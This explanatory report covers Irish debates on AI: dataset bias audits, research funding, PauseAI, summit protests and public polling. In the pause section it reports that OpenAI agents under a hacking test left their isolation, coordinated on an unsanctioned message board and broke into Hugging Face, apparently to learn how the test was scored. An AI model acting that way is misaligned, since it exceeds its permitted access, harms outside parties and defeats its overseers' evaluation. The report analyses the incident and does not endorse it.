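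Later studies by other teams give mixed results on how dataset size affects bias. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on more data made snap judgements of faces that more closely resembled human prejudices. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models and found that larger datasets were associated with less bias. They measured accuracy on the group each model handled worst, such as blond men in a test of hair colour. Their other test used types of car, so neither test bears directly on race and crime.

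There is better evidence that the content of the data matters. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label almost 200 million people in the dataset's images by apparent sex and ethnicity. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. How often each sex appeared with particular words also predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in models trained on the data. These findings support Birhane's main argument, that bias in these models comes largely from their data, better than her own comparisons of size do.

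### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023 because the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Birhane and her colleagues had warned about sexual violence in LAION-400M two years earlier. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection groups. The new version could not change models already trained on the old one. It also dealt mainly with illegal images, not with the hateful captions and stereotypes that Birhane had measured.

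### Objections to dataset audits

One objection to these audits is that the software they use makes mistakes. In Birhane and colleagues' examples, pysentimiento gave a headline about President Biden's spending and illegal immigrants a hate score of 0.9. Many people would call that headline hostile, but not everyone would call it hate speech. The paper also cites research in which similar programs wrongly marked tweets in African-American English as abusive more often than other tweets. A comparison between two datasets can still be sound if the errors are equally common in both, but nobody has shown that they are. People also disagree with each other. When Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label the ethnicity of the same faces, the agreement between them was only 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The software's agreement with people was almost as high, at 0.64.

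Another objection is that removing harmful material has drawbacks. A filter that deletes every text containing a slur also deletes accounts by people who have suffered racism, and a model that has never seen hate speech may be worse at recognising it. Birhane accepts much of this. Her 2023 paper on hateful captions warned that filters can erase marginalised languages and identities, and recommended publishing the scores so that users can set their own limits. A children's picture generator, for instance, needs a stricter limit than a general one.

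Careful selection of training data does seem to help. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on one curated dataset of about two billion pairs averaged 79 per cent on the car test for the group on which they did worst, against 54 per cent for models trained on unfiltered data of similar size. The models differed in other ways too, so selection may not explain the whole gap. *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing training data, repeated OpenAI's face test. Its models gave non-human labels to no more than 0.1 per cent of faces in any group, but in another test they misclassified about a fifth of Black men as women.

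The hardest objection to answer is that the companies behind today's leading models do not publish their training data. Birhane could audit LAION's data because it was open, so LAION received most of the criticism while competitors that disclosed less escaped it. Companies cite trade secrets and privacy, and disclosure could also help copyright owners sue them. Audits are also expensive. Downloading LAION-2B-en alone took 6.2 terabytes of storage, and Birhane and her colleagues wanted public bodies to help pay for independent auditors' computing.

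The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The summary can name the main sources, but it is not enough to count the slurs in them. The Irish regulators' power to demand training data does not extend to outside researchers.

### The AI Accountability Lab

The AI Accountability Lab began with a grant of just under €1.5 million from three foundations: the AI Collaborative, Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. The first two belong to the philanthropic network of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The lab is part of ADAPT, a State-funded research centre. The European AI & Society Fund later gave the lab about €200,000, according to Trinity College Dublin. The lab is using that grant to develop an auditing method that combines computing with theories of justice and existing law.

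Because so much training data is closed, the lab's recent work deals largely with things outsiders can still examine. In 2026 it published a method for judging the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires, and an accompanying article accused big developers of skirting this duty. It also evaluated AI companion apps and analysed the terms of use of generative AI services. The paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes the industry's influence on regulation and accuses governments of complicity.

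Birhane's most prominent recent study, published in Nature in 2025, was about surveillance. She, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri of Stanford University and others examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people. The researchers also found that authors often called people "objects", which hides what a technique is for.

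Software that stops a driverless car from hitting a pedestrian also extracts data about a person, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure spying, despite Scimex's headline. The fivefold rise partly reflects the growth of the field. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research institute at Georgetown University, warns that publication counts miss classified and unpublished company research, so the Nature study may have left out some of the most sensitive work.

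In February 2026 Birhane told an Oireachtas committee that generative AI was a "major threat" to truth, democratic processes and public trust. According to the ADAPT Centre's *Generative AI Poses "Major Threat" to Democracy* (2026), her example was a fake video in which Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the 2025 presidential election. Tens of thousands of people watched it on Facebook before Meta removed it. Connolly won by a wide margin, so the video did not change the result, but it could have done more damage in a close race. Birhane also argued that OpenAI and other large companies now operate on the scale of public infrastructure in Ireland without enough democratic oversight.

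### ADAPT, CeADAR and the question of funding

ADAPT, which Trinity hosts, brings together researchers from several Irish universities to work on subjects including language technology, machine translation, privacy and the ethics of AI. Research Ireland, the State's research agency, is its main funder. The EU's regional development fund also supports it, and companies pay for joint projects. The centre develops AI and also employs people who criticise it, so as a whole it is neither a critic nor a promoter of the technology.

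CeADAR, at University College Dublin, describes itself as Ireland's centre for applied AI. It builds prototypes for companies, trains their staff and lets small firms and public bodies try out AI before they invest in it. Its main State funders are Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish companies, and IDA Ireland, which attracts foreign ones. Both agencies answer to the enterprise department, which also oversees the new AI Office. CeADAR also receives EU funding as a European Digital Innovation Hub. It aims to spread the use of AI, and it treats risk mostly as a practical matter of helping organisations use AI responsibly and within the law.

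Public funding has not visibly stopped Birhane from criticising technology companies. Prabhu and Birhane acknowledged support for their 2020 audit from Science Foundation Ireland, a forerunner of Research Ireland, which also supported Birhane's part in the Nature study through ADAPT. That study ranked Microsoft, one of Ireland's largest technology employers, first among institutions whose research feeds into surveillance, and Trinity College Dublin included the ranking in its announcement. ADAPT also publicised her criticism of OpenAI.

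But Birhane is well known and has money from foundations that want critical research, so her experience is little guide to the position of a junior researcher whose salary depends on a company's project. Pressure can also come from event hosts. In July 2025 Birhane said that the organisers of a UN summit on AI in Geneva had made her remove references to Palestine and Israel from her slides shortly before she spoke. In an earlier study, Birhane and others found that the share of the most influential machine learning papers with authors tied to big technology companies rose from 13 per cent in 2008–09 to 47 per cent in 2018–19. This is some evidence of industry's influence on the field, but the figures do not show whether anyone suppressed criticism, and they are not specific to ADAPT or CeADAR.

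## The call to pause AI development, and Irish public opinion

While ICCL and Birhane want to change how companies and public bodies build and use AI, PauseAI wants companies to stop building more powerful systems for now. It targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Joep Meindertsma founded the movement in the Netherlands in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

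### What a pause would stop

Several other demands sound like a pause but would stop different things:

| Demand | What would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Development of more powerful frontier models | When developers can prove safety and democratic control is in place |
| Ban | Development or use of a type of AI | No planned end |
| Slowdown | Nothing outright, but developers would wait or test for longer between models | When the agreed limits lapse |
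| Moratorium on one use | A single application, such as police facial recognition | When lawmakers lift it |
| Moratorium on data centres | New buildings for computers, whatever the computers do | When government lifts it |

A pause on development would not in itself withdraw the models people already use. But a pause that lasts until frontier models are proven safe could continue indefinitely and become a ban in practice, because there is no agreement on what would count as proof.

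PauseAI wants governments to impose the pause through a global treaty. As a first step, it asks the heads of the leading AI companies to say that they would stop if everyone else did. According to PauseAI's *March Against the Machines*, all the companies would have to stop at the same time, and independent auditors would check each company and country. This condition addresses the problem that a company which stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors and might not make anyone safer. It also makes the promise easier to make, because an executive can agree while expecting that the others never will. PauseAI counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as the first to have agreed.

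### PauseAI Ireland and AI Safety Dublin

Very little is documented about PauseAI Ireland. PauseAI's page lists organisers of national chapters in 12 countries, and a separate director for the UK, but nobody for Ireland. Its chapter directory listed no Irish chapter in April 2026. An informal group could exist without appearing there, because PauseAI also relies on volunteers and local communities, and a chapter may have formed since then. Public records do not show who leads the Irish group, how many members it has, or whether it has held a protest or met any politicians.

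The wider movement is small but growing. PauseAI reported more than 600 members when it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. Its British group is among the most active. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The British group also wrote an open letter that 63 UK politicians signed, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Neither the march nor the letter is evidence of support in Ireland.

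Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that people worried about catastrophic risk have neglected this kind of public campaigning, and that it could make regulation more likely to succeed. If they are right, the lack of a visible Irish group matters, because Irish politicians hear about AI mainly from companies, and from rights groups and unions with other priorities.

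AI Safety Dublin is better documented. Its *Community* page describes an open community of more than 200 people that in 2024 ran two courses on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and one on AI policy. The latest dated event on the page is a meetup in January 2025. The group welcomes anyone who thinks AI safety is important and does not ask members to support a pause. Some may well support one, but others who study these risks prefer better testing or regulation.

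### The October protests and the workers' summit

The groups that announced a protest at the Dublin AI summit of 14 October 2026 had concerns other than pausing AI development. Casey (2026), in *Protest to take place at International AI Summit in Dublin next week*, named People Before Profit, a left-wing party, and two groups called Your Tech = Their Deaths and Pals for Palestine Ireland. The summit was also an obvious occasion for pause campaigners, and PauseAI has protested at such events since the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023.

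The protest did take place. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) describes "a cluster of protesters" whose placards dealt with the environmental, social and military effects of AI. The article does not name the groups or estimate their numbers, and it records no demand for a pause. Delegates also had to pass a picket of public sector workers, who were taking part in a national strike rather than protesting about AI.

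The protesters also objected to the shortage of independent or critical speakers. A few days earlier, Carolan (2026) had reported in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that business had 37 of the 45 speaking slots. Another seven went to European commissioners and members of the Irish government, and one to a trade unionist whom the organisers added late. The programme included no academics or civil society groups, which bears out the worry IHREC had raised in its letters.

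Some of the missing speakers were at the Workers' AI Counter Summit, which a technology workers' branch of the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) organised in Dublin on 10 and 11 October. DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), the branch's programme page, listed Birhane as a speaker on the people who label and check data for AI companies. Other topics included data centres, human rights and a union drive at Google DeepMind.

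The event's slogan was "Workers Against Slopaganda", but its organisers did not ask for a halt to AI. CWU's *GSG 26-26 Workers' AI Counter Summit* (2026), a circular to members, said that the purpose was not to oppose technology or its use at work. The union wants collective bargaining over how employers introduce AI. Ian McArdle, its deputy general secretary, complained in Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers' AI Counter-Summit* that Irish private-sector employers can refuse to deal with a union, which leaves many workers without a say. Members at Covalen, a contractor for Meta, had already picketed over job losses they blamed on AI. A pause would do little for these workers, because employers could keep replacing people with existing models.

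Other Irish protests have focused on AI-generated sexual images and data centres rather than frontier AI development. About 20 people gathered outside X's Dublin offices after users of its Grok model made sexual images of real people. They wanted stronger laws against image-based abuse (Spearman, *Protest outside X offices in Dublin over AI deepfakes*). Around 2,000 people marched through the city on 7 November 2026 for a moratorium on new data centres. Their main concerns were electricity bills, energy security and the climate (Conlon, 2026, *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres*). Data centres use almost a quarter of Ireland's electricity, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland, which took part in the march. An Irish moratorium could make computing power scarcer, but companies could train the same models in another country.

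### The argument for a pause

The case for a pause, and for campaigning for one in Ireland, depends on four claims:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control.
2. Methods for keeping it safe are developing too slowly.
3. Countries could agree on a pause and check that everyone was keeping to it.
4. Ireland has enough influence to help bring this about.

The first claim became an Irish news story in June 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said that a global pause would "likely be a good thing" because AI might escape human control. Like PauseAI, it said that a pause would work only if everyone took part. Birhane rejected the warning in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. She said there was "no substantial evidence" that Claude was becoming autonomous, because experts and contractors still had to check its work. She also accused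 the company of trying to escape responsibility for decisions that people make by blaming a computer network.

Evidence from later in the year supports part of her case. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt, a technology news site. This is compatible with the Irish Examiner's report that Claude did about 80 per cent of the coding on its own platform, since a model can write most of the code while people decide what it should do. Google DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its progress. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

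An incident in July is harder to reconcile with Birhane's view. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

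OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack an outside company. Software that depends on people for most of its work can therefore still do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Birhane spoke before the attack, and her claim that there was no substantial evidence of autonomy is now out of date. The incident still falls well short of AI permanently escaping human control, the outcome PauseAI fears most. Birhane's point about responsibility also stands, because OpenAI's staff designed the test and the barriers that failed.

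The attack also supports the second claim, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. At the Dublin summit, a Google DeepMind co-founder called recent incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Opponents of a pause can reply that researchers learn about such failures by testing powerful models, so halting development could hold back safety research. Supporters would say that existing models already present more problems than researchers have solved.

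Some Irish critics of the warnings have different reasons from Birhane's. Ian Dodson, who runs the Dublin training company AICertified, told the Irish Examiner that Anthropic was making the most of its image as the "good" AI company after falling out with the Trump administration. He thought an apocalypse unlikely but worried that AI could break modern encryption and set off an arms race. In 2023, Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, objected to the idea of a pause. AI was far weaker then, so his view may have changed.

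In the Irish Times column *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, O'Connell (2026) complained that the people who issue these warnings never seem able to name a project or company that could be shut down. This is a fair criticism of executives who keep building the products they warn about. It fits PauseAI less well, because PauseAI names the companies and says what they should stop doing. The warning that prompted the column was also fairly specific. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies urged a move to newer standards. They did not say which algorithms were affected, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the danger.

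### Could countries agree, and does Ireland matter?

Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor the power, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. As training methods improve, developers also need less computing power to train an equally capable model. A treaty would therefore need limits that inspectors could tighten over time, and it would have to give them access to information that companies and armed forces prefer to keep secret.

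In September 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement that Norway and Finland led during the UN General Assembly. It is a non-binding declaration by individual leaders, though NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) calls it a UN resolution. The 22 signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when AI passed agreed levels of ability.

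The declaration does not call for a pause, but an institution of this kind could help run one. It also accepts much of PauseAI's first two claims, warning that AI systems have gained unauthorised access to real-world systems and that development may outpace efforts to manage the risks. The leaders of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, did not sign it. The White House preferred a voluntary safety accord with six American AI and chip companies.

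Ireland's influence over a pause is mostly diplomatic, because the European Commission, not an Irish regulator, supervises general-purpose AI models. As holder of the presidency of the Council of the EU, Ireland chaired the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws that critics regard as deregulation. The chair can shape a compromise but not dictate it.

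The Irish government also has strong reasons not to offend the companies. Carolan noted before the summit that Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40 per cent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025. In *Who was the Government AI conference actually for?*, Carolan (2026) compared the country's reliance on foreign investment to golden handcuffs. Supporting a declaration that asks companies to test their models puts little of this money at risk, but supporting a treaty that stopped them from developing their main products would risk far more. On the day of the summit, an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called the questions about AI "real, serious and potentially existential", so concern about extreme risks is no longer confined to campaigners.

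### What polls show about the Irish public

Microsoft estimated in September 2026 that 49.9 per cent of Ireland's working-age population used AI, the highest share in Europe and the third highest in the world. Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from devices, adjusted for differences between countries, rather than on an opinion poll. NewsIreland.EU pointed out that the company has a large interest in the spread of AI. In *Artificial intelligence and humanity*, a column in The Journal, Siobhán O'Sullivan (2026) likewise described Ireland as adopting AI faster than many other countries.

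People may use AI because their employer expects it, so use is a poor measure of approval. The polling company Ipsos asks people directly how they feel about AI in its AI Monitor, a yearly online survey of about 30 countries. The survey includes around 500 people in Ireland, so an Irish result can easily be four percentage points too high or too low. In 2024, Ipsos found that people in English-speaking countries, including Ireland, were more nervous about products that use AI than people in most of continental Europe. Ipsos asks separately whether these products make people nervous and whether they make them excited, and many people say yes to both, so a newspaper could report the same survey as evidence of fear or of enthusiasm.

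KPMG, which advises companies on AI, and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Ireland, about trust in AI in the winter of 2024–25. In advanced economies, 39 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 57 per cent in emerging economies. These are averages across many countries, so Ireland's own result may differ. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, 84 per cent of people across the EU agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Careful management is hard to oppose, so this figure is weak evidence of which rules people would accept or what they would give up for them.

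The effect of wording is also clear in a poll that Ipsos conducted in January 2024 for ICCL and Uplift, an Irish campaign group. In the poll, 74 per cent of people in Ireland wanted stricter regulation of the algorithms that choose what social media users see. A larger share, 82 per cent, wanted companies to be made to stop using data about matters such as people's sexual desires, health and political views to select videos for them, unless they had asked for this. ICCL announced the second result as public support for switching off "toxic" algorithms. The question mentioned some of the most sensitive kinds of data but not drawbacks such as less relevant recommendations, so 82 per cent is probably a high estimate. Even so, a majority this large would be unlikely to disappear with more neutral wording.

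Support for a pause also depends on how the question is worded. In American polls in 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent in favour of pausing some AI research and 25 per cent against, after telling people about arguments on both sides. The polling company YouGov found between 58 and 61 per cent in favour with several other wordings. Polls of Americans from 2023 can't show what people in Ireland think now. An Irish poll would also need to specify how long the pause would last and whether other countries would join, because someone who supports a six-month global pause might well oppose an indefinite one that applied only in Europe.
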